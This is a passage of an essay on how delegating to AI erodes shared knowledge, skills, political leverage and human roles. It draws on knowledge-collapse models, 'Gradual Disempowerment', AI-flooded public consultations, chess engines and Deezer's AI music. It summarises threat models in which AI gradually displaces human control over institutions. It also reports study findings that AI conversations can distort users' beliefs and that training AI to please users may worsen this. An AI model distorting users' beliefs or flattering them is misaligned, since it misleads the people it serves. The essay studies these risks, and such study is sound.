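The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. Each period, people's effort adds to the precision, and then change in the world, such as new laws or diseases, adds a fixed amount to the variance. Suppose precision starts at 1, effort adds 1, and change adds 0.5 to the variance. Effort raises precision to 2, which lowers the variance to 0.5. Change then raises the variance back to 1, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves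 everyone's effort, precision falls to about 0.86 after one period and would eventually settle at 0.78 if effort stayed at half. But people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own situation, so they make still less effort and knowledge falls further.

How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. Below it, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Above it, general knowledge dwindles to nothing once it falls past a tipping point, and sufficiently accurate AI causes this *knowledge collapse* however much knowledge the community starts with. AI advice then becomes worthless too, because nobody knows enough to use it.

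More accurate AI can therefore make people better off at first and worse off later. As advice approaches perfection, further improvements help less, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm. The results of Acemoglu and colleagues imply that, in very large communities where a collapse is possible, the most beneficial accuracy is at least four fifths of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain.

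Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies widely between fields. Doctors and lawyers keep learning because of licensing, legal liability and their reputations, while someone who only wants to fix a spreadsheet may stop at once. This is a strong objection to predicting a general collapse, but it is less reassuring about nearly perfect AI. In the original model, nearly perfect advice drives general knowledge towards zero even when the elasticity is below 4, because it leaves people with almost nothing to gain from their own effort.

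A stronger objection is that AI also produces general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions any biologist can use. AI can also increase what people contribute, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. General knowledge grows if AI adds more than people stop adding. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some general knowledge without human help, and find that some knowledge then remains even in the worst outcome. How much remains depends on how good AI is at generating it, and AlphaFold suggests that AI is very good at this in some fields.

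Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations. In a real profession, older members who learned before AI work alongside younger ones for decades and can teach them. This would slow the loss, but by less if the firms had stopped hiring newcomers to teach.

The best direct evidence of people sharing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have moved some of these discussions to private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge would survive but outsiders couldn't see it.

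The MIT Stone Center, which published the original paper, describes a policy to protect shared knowledge by suspending AI advice until public knowledge recovers and then permanently capping the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is unrealistic because no developer wants to make its own product worse. They would rather improve how people pool their knowledge, which always raises welfare in the original model.

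Practitioners who remain in a profession may do poorer work as its shared knowledge declines. But their clients won't necessarily switch to AI, because in this model AI advice also loses value. A human translator is at a particular disadvantage only if the AI can keep improving without the forum and she can't.

### Borrowed competence

A profession can also keep its members and clients while the members become less able to work without AI. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) calls the ability to reason and check things unaided *cognitive capital*. It defines *cognitive debt* as the accumulated work that a person has produced with AI and couldn't have produced, checked or corrected alone. Normally the debt is invisible, and output depends on the person's own ability multiplied by the boost from AI. When the AI fails or a task is beyond it, the boost shrinks and the debt directly reduces output.

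Part of this harm falls on the person who ran up the debt, but Meng also identifies three external costs. One is a greater risk of everyone failing at once. If translators all rely on the same AI and it misreads a new type of clause, the mistake appears in thousands of contracts. Another is the loss of people who could catch such mistakes. A translator who can check a contract unaided also protects people who aren't her clients, because they may copy her wording or ask for her opinion, but nobody pays her to keep up that ability.

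The third external cost is an arms race. In the model, anyone who produces less than the average incurs a penalty, such as a lower wage or a worse ranking, in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose the penalty is half the shortfall. A translator who produces 10 units when the average is 10 gets the full value of 10. If her colleagues adopt AI and the average rises to 14, she gets only 8 for the same work. She can avoid the penalty by using AI too. Once everyone has caught up, the penalty disappears, but they have all taken on debt to keep the same relative position. The parents bidding for their teenagers' AI subscriptions were under similar pressure.

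People in the model also become more confident the longer they go without a failure, even though their growing dependence on AI makes failure more likely. After a failure, pressure to maintain output can lead them to fix the AI's mistakes with more AI. The most skilled people use AI the most because they benefit the most from it, and they can end up less able to work without it than colleagues who started with less skill. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the economy's ratio of cognitive debt to cognitive capital.

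These results assume that the debt grows faster than unaided ability fades and that, as in Baumann and colleagues' collaboration game, AI gets worse as people rely on it more. These assumptions may not hold, and the ratio that sets the tax would be hard to measure. But the arms race can occur even if AI doesn't get worse, because it requires only that employers or clients compare people's output, and many already do.

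### When a role closes and when it only shrinks

When customers have less to spend, a role usually becomes rarer and worse paid. Pupils who quit piano lessons because their parents lost work would come back if their parents found work again, and a few families will probably keep paying for lessons throughout. Clients who leave because AI does the job well enough threaten the role more, since higher incomes won't bring them back. The two losses can also combine. A translator who has lost so many clients to AI that she needs all the rest can't stay in business if another leaves because its own customers have stopped spending.

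When training fails, a role can close to newcomers while the people already in it do well. Consider a profession of 1,000 people with careers of 30 years, which needs about 33 recruits a year. If recruitment fell permanently by 19%, the profession would take in about 27 people a year and eventually settle at around 810 members. If recruitment stopped altogether, half the members would be gone after 15 years and all of them after 30, even if clients still wanted human experts. As experts became scarce, their fees would rise, giving firms a reason to start training people again. This could save the role if firms acted while there were still experts to teach, but someone who was 22 when hiring stopped might be 40 when it resumed.

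The number of people in a role can stay the same even if they lose shared knowledge or the ability to work without AI. A firm might still employ ten translators who sign off on translations of contracts that only the AI has really read. A newcomer who wants to do the work properly could join them, but she would have to learn how from people who no longer do it themselves.

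## Political influence that rests on being needed

When other people delegate to AI, a person can lose influence in public life without any change to their formal role. Their *formal role* is what the rules entitle them to do, such as vote or sit on a jury. Their *influence* is what changes because they vote, work or refuse to work. Similarly, translators who sign off on contracts that only an AI has read still have their jobs, but others can no longer learn much from their signatures.

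Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on closing its library. If 600 of them ask the same AI how to vote, and they all get the same answer and follow it, that answer decides the result whatever the other 400 do. A law guaranteeing the right to vote wouldn't help the 400, because they still have that right. A party with 600 loyal supporters could have the same effect, and an AI might answer differently depending on what each voter told it.

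### Why institutions serve people

The fullest argument that people's influence depends on being needed comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
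3. If AI reduces the need for people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the law to get richer.
6. If enough goes wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps so completely that they can't meet their basic needs.

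Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will displace those who choose to keep humans in important jobs. A firm whose managers review every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country that insists on human generals may fear a neighbour that doesn't. The translator faced the same pressure when her colleagues began offering next-day delivery. This can happen without any AI seeking power or any person planning it.

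For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The five they judged most severe included AI races between companies or states and the centralisation of power. These ratings concern danger in general and don't measure how much of people's present influence comes from being needed. That is hard to measure because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

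### Governments that can do without taxpayers

The closest thing to such a society is a *rentier state*, a country whose government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens of these states participate less in politics, and that the governments can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Other governments needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

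Suppose a government raises $60 billion of its $100 billion annual budget by taxing wages. A policy that drives a tenth of its workers abroad will cost it about $6 billion a year. If taxes on AI companies later supply $90 billion and taxes on wages $10 billion, the same policy will cost it about $1 billion. The workers have the same legal rights in both cases, but in the second the government has less reason to care whether they stay.

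Giving people a share of the AI companies' profits wouldn't restore this influence. A basic income might replace some of the spending that businesses lose when they lay people off, but it would also make citizens dependent on the government for money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on the state to protect them from the economy just as their influence over the state was weakening.

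History gives this argument only partial support. Norway was a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. It also still taxes its people heavily, so it is an imperfect test, but it suggests that established institutions can survive when a government receives a lot of money that doesn't come from taxpayers. Being needed also isn't enough to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labor of enslaved people, who had no vote and few ways to refuse. People gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold what others want and those others would struggle to get it elsewhere.

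Political influence of this kind lasts only while others have no replacement for the person, whereas a translator keeps her role as long as clients leave the work to her. A person can therefore lose political influence while still in the job, as soon as a machine could do the work.

### Voters, jurors, officials and soldiers

A vote carries weight as long as ministers, officials, courts and soldiers treat the result as binding, even if they don't need the voter for anything else. A pensioner who pays little tax and will never join the army has the same vote as a surgeon, and parties work hard to win it. This is probably the best reason to think voters could keep their influence in an economy run largely by AI.

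Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. If politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, voters choose little more than who asks the questions. A government that didn't need its citizens' work or cooperation would also lose less by cutting back their rights. A pensioner's vote is safe today partly because a government that cancelled an election might face a general strike, unpaid taxes and police who refused to clear the streets. That protection depends on other people being needed, so the pensioner could lose it when employers and ministers replace those people with AI.

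Jurors have firmer legal protection than people who depend on clients, since a client can leave but a court that has to use a jury can't. A juror's influence still depends on the court accepting the verdict and on the other jurors being willing to argue about it. That influence can extend well beyond a single case. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries couldn't change the law, but they could make it hard to enforce, and they often valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief.

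Delegation could weaken this influence even if every juror thinks independently. Defendants might accept an AI's ruling to avoid waiting two years for a trial. Juries would then keep their powers but hear few cases. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will help write and interpret laws until people can't understand them without its help. Jurors who need an AI to explain the charge would find it hard to decide that the law is too harsh.

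Civil servants have influence because ministers need them to carry out policy. This puts officials in a position to warn that a plan won't work, or to notice that a rule makes no sense for a particular family. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI appeals to governments partly because it wouldn't take bribes, build its own power base or challenge an order out of conviction. Most citizens would welcome an end to bribery, but the discretion that lets one official demand a bribe also lets another refuse to cut off a sick man's benefits, and replacing officials with AI removes both possibilities.

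Soldiers are a clear example of people whose influence rests on being needed. Suppose a president wants 1,000 soldiers to break up a peaceful protest by force. If 300 are likely to refuse, the order may fail, and a president who expects this may never give it. If ten operators can do the same job with armed drones, the president needs only those ten to obey. The other 990 can keep their rank and pay, but they can no longer stop the order by refusing.

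Soldiers don't always use this influence well. They can refuse to fire on a crowd, but they can also overthrow an elected government. Automation passes some of their influence to the machines' operators and maintenance engineers, but there are fewer of them, and a government can choose them for their loyalty. A large army drawn from the whole population is harder to turn against that population. Kulveit and colleagues see this difficulty as one of the main checks on governments.

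### Letters and public comments

Citizens who write to a representative need someone to read their messages and treat them as a sign of what people care about. As with job applicants' cover letters, the effort of writing used to show that the sender cared, and it also limited how many people wrote. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments often make their procedures difficult on purpose to limit demand, and that AI undermines this.

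Suppose a representative's assistant has five hours a week for letters. If 50 arrive, each gets six minutes. If AI makes letters so easy to write that 500 arrive, each gets 36 seconds. Someone who spends an evening on a letter still has the right to send it, but it gets a tenth of the attention it would have had.

In Britain, about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), which cites the Guardian. A Chinese account of the same Guardian story, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), adds that the union representing MPs' staff says caseloads in some offices have at least doubled. Some public bodies have set word limits on complaints, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

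AI may be writing both the letters constituents send to their MPs and the replies they get back. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, notes that MPs have been criticised for using AI to help answer constituents, and argues that people hold politicians to a standard they no longer apply to themselves. That seems a fair defence of the MPs. But a constituent who wrote her own letter, and wanted her representative to think about it, gets an AI-written reply because other constituents used AI to write theirs.

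In June 2025, AI-assisted comments overwhelmed an official decision in Southern California. The region's air quality board was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board usually receives a handful of comments on each item, but this time more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

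According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. Those three still had the right to comment, but someone else seems to have commented in their names.

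The headline is stronger than the evidence. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign contacted over half a million people, so many of the senders may have meant what they sent. Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board was under other pressures too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant behind the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

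Automated responses to government consultations don't always succeed. Research described in University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) found that bots had submitted 76% of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking and vaping. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses, and almost all of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded them, and the ban went ahead.

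That consultation took place in 2023, and there is no evidence that AI wrote the responses. The flagged ones contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. This probably made them easier to spot than 90,000 different letters would have been. The researchers also couldn't check the department's method, so they can't rule out that the department discarded some real people's answers.

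Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar problems across countries. They define *agentic flooding* as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that seriously strains a public service. They found 84 possible cases in 11 countries, including consultations on environmental projects in Germany, local plans in Britain and energy policy in Japan. In 58 cases, officials said that AI was involved. They stress that their method can't show that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT, and they describe the effects so far as moderate.

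Most of these requests seem to have come from ordinary people acting in good faith. AI may give people who write poorly or don't know the rules their first real chance to be heard. Confident letter-writers used to have some of their influence because other people found it hard to write, and it isn't obvious that they had a right to keep that influence. The best argument against flooding is therefore that it affects everyone's letters, rather than that articulate people lose their advantage.

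The effect depends on how governments respond. In the German and Japanese consultations, officials dismissed responses in batches, and in Japan they also blocked some internet addresses. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and added obstacles, such as fees or limits on access, in 14. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to become the usual response because they are quick to introduce, but warn that they most deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), mySociety also fears that governments will ration access in new ways without thinking it through. People who never used AI could then have to pay fees introduced because of other people's use of it.

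Officials still make the decisions. In most of the cases, an AI tool handles one step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment, and many countries restrict fully automated decisions. But when citizens have AI write their letters, they give officials a reason to have AI read them, and an official who sees only a summary is less likely to notice a letter that should change her mind.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

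People might also lose influence through their own use of AI, if it leads them to say things they don't mean. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. In one example, a person wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the authorities, so they ask an AI to draft a public comment, which fails to express what they think. The person still understands the issue and cares about it, but their action no longer reflects their values.

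The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe for each of the three problems. In a validation test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI might badly distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

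The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may not come back to tell the AI. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its AI to please users could make the problem worse.

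These figures are useful evidence of how AI affects its users, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how it affects everyone else. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which people see their situation clearly and act on their values but are thwarted by circumstances, such as someone who values deep friendships but whose friends have other priorities. By this definition, neither the translator nor a citizen whose careful letter gets 36 seconds of attention is disempowered. Both could lose their influence even if the measured rate of disempowerment were zero.

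Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to *Gradual Disempowerment* by arguing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. Such teams could win by doing more work, even if they express their members' values less faithfully, and important work would then gradually reflect people's values less. The gas appliance campaign fits the first part of this argument, because residents who wrote their own comments competed with a consultant who had an AI-powered platform and a large contact list. But for most of the 20,000 comments, nobody knows whether they expressed the senders' views, and the study didn't compare the work of such teams with the work of people alone.

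### Whether people would let it happen

The forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that people won't stop the process in time. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this assumption is unrealistic. In this view, gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, and treat the public as onlookers.

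Jedlička lists several social processes that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about a technology, and this can affect what happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People also organise, as the English textile workers known as Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Early choices can be hard to undo, and the European Union, China and the United States are already regulating AI differently. Some people may grow attached to AI, and others may resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom.

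These reactions could come before the technology people fear. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect or even prevent that AI's development. Forecasting disempowerment might then help prevent it.

This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also propose countermeasures, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But they say little about when public resistance succeeds, so Jedlička is right that their forecast is less certain than it can sound. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them.

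The claim that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them could be true even if the rest of the forecast is wrong. Suppose one country automates most of its army, and AI never improves again. The rest of the world may be unaffected, and a later government may reverse the decision, but in the meantime that country's soldiers have lost most of their power to refuse. The forecast adds that the same thing will happen across most institutions, that each loss will make the others worse, and that people won't be able to reverse it. Jedlička's objections apply mainly to these further claims.

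Resistance often works because the people resisting are needed. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI, had leverage because the studios wanted scripts. The Luddites had less, since their employers could replace broken looms and hire other workers to run them. People who plan to resist once the harm is obvious may no longer have anything to withhold. Voters are in a better position because, even after employers stop needing them, they can elect a government that restricts AI, as long as officials and soldiers will still carry out its decisions.

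## Roles that survive when others delegate

A novelist whose book is being translated into English might insist on a human translator, even if a machine could produce a better version overnight, because she wants somebody to have read the book closely and cared how it sounded. If enough customers feel this way about enough kinds of work, other people's delegation does much less harm than the translator's case suggests. Machines take over the contracts and delivery notes, but people keep the work that customers want a person to do, and that work may become more valued.

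How far this objection goes depends on why the customer wants a person. In sport, the achievement is what matters, so a marathon is still worth running even though a motorcycle can cover the course in half an hour. In much care work, the relationship matters at least as much as the task, and a widower may look forward to his carer's visits more than to the clean kitchen. Patients want a surgeon who can be held responsible if an operation goes wrong. A collector may pay for a painter's canvas but not for a perfect copy because he values the painting's human origin.

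These reasons protect human work to different degrees. Someone who admires an achievement needs the person to have done the work, whereas someone who wants a person to answer for the work may not mind how much of it a machine did. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) estimates how far AI could replace people in different occupations. Surgical assistants and physical medicine physicians come near the bottom of its index, level with roofers, although AI could in theory do their diagnostic work. The paper attributes this to liability and the demand for human accountability. But risk is one of the two factors in its model, so the result partly restates an assumption. Liability also does more to keep a person signing off on decisions than to keep people making them. A hospital could have one doctor answer for diagnoses that used to take twenty doctors to make.

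### Occupations people want to keep human

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the survey's design. Each person read the official descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. They rated whether AI, as it is now, should help workers with each occupation's core tasks and whether it should take those tasks over. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost.

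A majority supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with current AI and in 58.3% with the better and cheaper AI. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality and should fade as AI improves.

Friis and Riley also measured *moral repugnance*, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. They scored each occupation from 1 to 7 using seven questions, such as whether people would feel betrayed to discover AI in the job. An occupation counted as repugnant to automate if its average was above the midpoint of 4 by more than sampling error could explain. About 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits whatever the AI could do.

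This is good evidence that some objections don't depend on performance, but it doesn't show how many jobs they would protect. The 12% is a share of occupations, and some occupations employ far more people than others. Averages also hide disagreement. If 18 people give an occupation a 6 and seven give it a 2, it counts as repugnant to automate, though more than a quarter of the raters see little wrong with it. Losing customers like those seven to AI may be enough to put a small practice out of business. And someone without children can firmly believe that childcare should stay human, but parents decide whether to pay for it.

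A person can also keep a role while AI takes over some of the work. In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94–96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work. Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications professionals drew the line task by task in their own jobs. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write all of it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Someone in marketing would let AI extend a promotional image but not create a whole show poster. If therapists make similar choices and gradually become more permissive, therapy could remain a human occupation while AI supplies an increasing share of the judgement.

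### Chess with and without engines

The Spectator notes that chess engines, programs that analyse positions and choose moves, are now stronger than the human world champion, but people still play. Over-the-board tournaments, where opponents sit face to face, ban engines during games. In correspondence chess, players may have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The two forms have nearly the same rules, so they offer a rare comparison between a contest where people may delegate and one where they may not.

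Where chess players may use engines, almost nobody wins. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts draws at around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th world championship final, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that every one was a draw.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with a margin of two, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. He once beat opponents by finding strong moves that the engines of the time overlooked, but in the 32nd final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a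 draw under the rules, so he had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

Draws are common among the best over-the-board players too. Fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, which The Spectator attributes to modern players making far fewer mistakes. But a player can still dominate. Sindarov won the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion, with six more wins than losses, the best score in the event's modern format according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026).

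Far more people play without engines. ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* counts 1,643,067 players on the international chess federation's list in about May 2025, of whom 502,209 had ratings for slow games. Chess.com, a website that treats engine help as cheating, averaged 9.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026, up 17.7% in a year, according to *The Board Report* (2026). By contrast, Lockwood's *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress* (2025) estimates that the ICCF's kind of chess appeals to "no more than a few thousand worldwide". The ICCF was short of money, and its 2025 congress received proposals to abolish prize money and raise entry fees by half.

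Engines can't explain all of this gap. Correspondence chess let people play opponents who lived far away, and they can now do that live on the internet. Many people also don't want a game that lasts a year. Still, correspondence chess isn't obviously dying. Tani reports that entries for the world championship stages are stable overall and rose 22.78% in the preliminaries. The number of players in title qualification tournaments, however, fell from 1,086 in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025. The ICCF awarded 841 titles in 14 months, compared with 462 in the previous 12 months (Frerichs, 2026, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*). Some people evidently like competing with an engine's help, or at least like earning titles. Organisers are also trying to make the games more decisive. Nickel describes a trial with 13 players in which a draw can be worth three points to the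 side with more pieces and one to the other.

The draw rates are therefore better evidence about engines than the participation figures. But even they don't support leaving delegation to individual choice, because engine-free chess has survived under a rule that binds both players. If everyone at an over-the-board tournament could choose whether to use an engine, players who declined would lose to players who used one, and most serious players would soon feel they had to use one too. Slow chess doesn't require engines either, since Lichess, a free chess website, has hosted a correspondence tournament that prohibited them.

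Chess also differs from translation in that most players pay to play, which limits what we can learn from it. They need only an opponent who also wants to play, and the game is a participatory good for both of them. Nobody depended on club players to supply good moves, so engines took no customers from them by playing better. Professional players do need an audience, but few players are professionals.

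### AI music on Deezer

Musicians are closer to the translator, because they need listeners who could get music elsewhere. In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer published figures that seem to show strong loyalty to human musicians. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is 0.3% of all streams.

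However, Deezer gives AI tracks less chance of reaching listeners than other music. It keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for their low share of streams. Deezer has also labelled AI music since June 2025, which may put off people who would have enjoyed it. And people uploaded much of the music to collect royalties on fake streams, not to reach human listeners. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how many people are trying to win an audience with AI.

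The comparison between uploads and streams is also uneven, because uploads are new tracks while streams cover Deezer's whole catalogue, including famous songs from decades ago. A new track by an unknown human band probably gets few listeners too. To learn about listeners' taste, Deezer would have to recommend AI tracks and human tracks by equally unknown artists to similar listeners, and show labels to only some of them.

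Deezer first removed AI songs from playlists partly to find out how many people were choosing to listen to them, according to Michigan Public (2025), and about 70% of those songs' streams turned out to be fraudulent. This suggests that few people were looking for AI music at the time, but it doesn't show whether they would have minded hearing it. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands have had millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how they made the music.

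Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 45% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. But 97% of respondents couldn't tell the difference in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, so many of those who want the filter must want something other than better sound. They may want a person to have meant the song, or they may want musicians to get paid. Either way, they need somebody else to tell them which songs are AI-generated.

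Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. This individual setting is useful for listeners, but it helps a musician only if enough of her potential listeners switch it on.

### Doing something because another person wants you to

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a more extreme future, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture built around leisure could give people enough to live for. In *deep redundancy*, even exercise and study become pointless, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and AI could edit new skills into their brains.

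Bostrom is still optimistic. Lives in such a world could be full of pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls *artificial purpose*. Hammerton notes that this conflicts with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world. If all human effort is redundant, it produces nothing that wouldn't have existed anyway. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories.

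Other people's wishes can meet Metz's condition directly. Suppose a woman asks her brother to give a speech at her wedding. AI could write and deliver a funnier one, but because she cares who gives it, his effort produces something that no machine can. This purpose is also less artificial than a challenge that AI invents to keep him busy. Yudkowsky's complaint about roles that exist only to supply meaning doesn't apply, as long as she has her own reason for wanting the speech and isn't asking only to make her brother feel useful.

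Wishes like this could give people real purpose however good AI becomes, but they mostly come from family and friends. The translator's clients don't care whether she is the one who translates a contract. Even the novelist would probably accept another good translator. A person with no close family might have skills that many strangers used to need, but nobody who wants a speech from them.

A bride's wish for her brother to write his own wedding speech can also change as others delegate. After attending ten weddings with brilliant AI-written speeches, she may worry that his will embarrass them both. He would then have the same reason to use AI as a job applicant who writes her own cover letters.

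### How many people these roles can support

A preference for humans supports more jobs when each worker can serve only a few customers. One singer's recordings can reach everybody who likes them, so even if every listener refused AI music, a few singers could get most of the streams and thousands of others could still fail to make a living. A childminder can look after only a handful of children, so parents who refuse to leave their children with a machine keep many childminders in work. Friis and Riley's results are encouraging here because therapists and childcare workers serve few people at a time.

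Surviving jobs such as childcare can't replace every role that disappears. Families won't need more childminders just because more people want the work. Some former translators would also be bad with small children or unhappy looking after them. A person who has organised her life around languages benefits from the survival of childcare mainly if she has a child who needs it.

If the surviving roles gain prestige, the few translators left may earn more and be more admired than before, but this doesn't help the many who had to leave.

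### When the human costs much more

People who say they would never accept a machine may choose one if a human costs much more. Friis and Riley told respondents that the advanced AI would cost much less, but nobody in the survey had to pay the difference. Suppose a couple values a session with a human counsellor at $60 more than a session with AI, and the counsellor charges $100. If the AI charges $50, they pay the extra $50 and see the counsellor. If it charges $5, the difference is $95 and they use the AI, even though their preference for a human counsellor hasn't changed.

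Rising incomes could keep the counsellor in work. If AI makes food, housing and legal advice cheaper, the couple will have more money left over and may be willing to pay an extra $100 for a human counsellor. This is the best economic argument for expecting human services to flourish, and it is quite plausible for people who gain from automation, but less so for those who have lost their income to it. Human services could then survive mainly for the rich, while everyone else uses machines they would rather not use.

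Some evidence suggests that people act against such preferences. Many of the parents whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied wanted no student to have AI but allowed their own teenager to use it. Unlike those parents, a couple choosing a counsellor has no rivals to keep up with, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that what people want for society predicts what they will buy.

### Whether buyers can tell

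A preference for human work can protect the people who do it only if buyers can tell which work is human. Officials at a chess tournament can watch the players and search them for phones, but they can't do this to correspondence players, who play from home. One reader who commented on Nickel's article said the federation didn't ban computers because it could catch people only by statistical methods.

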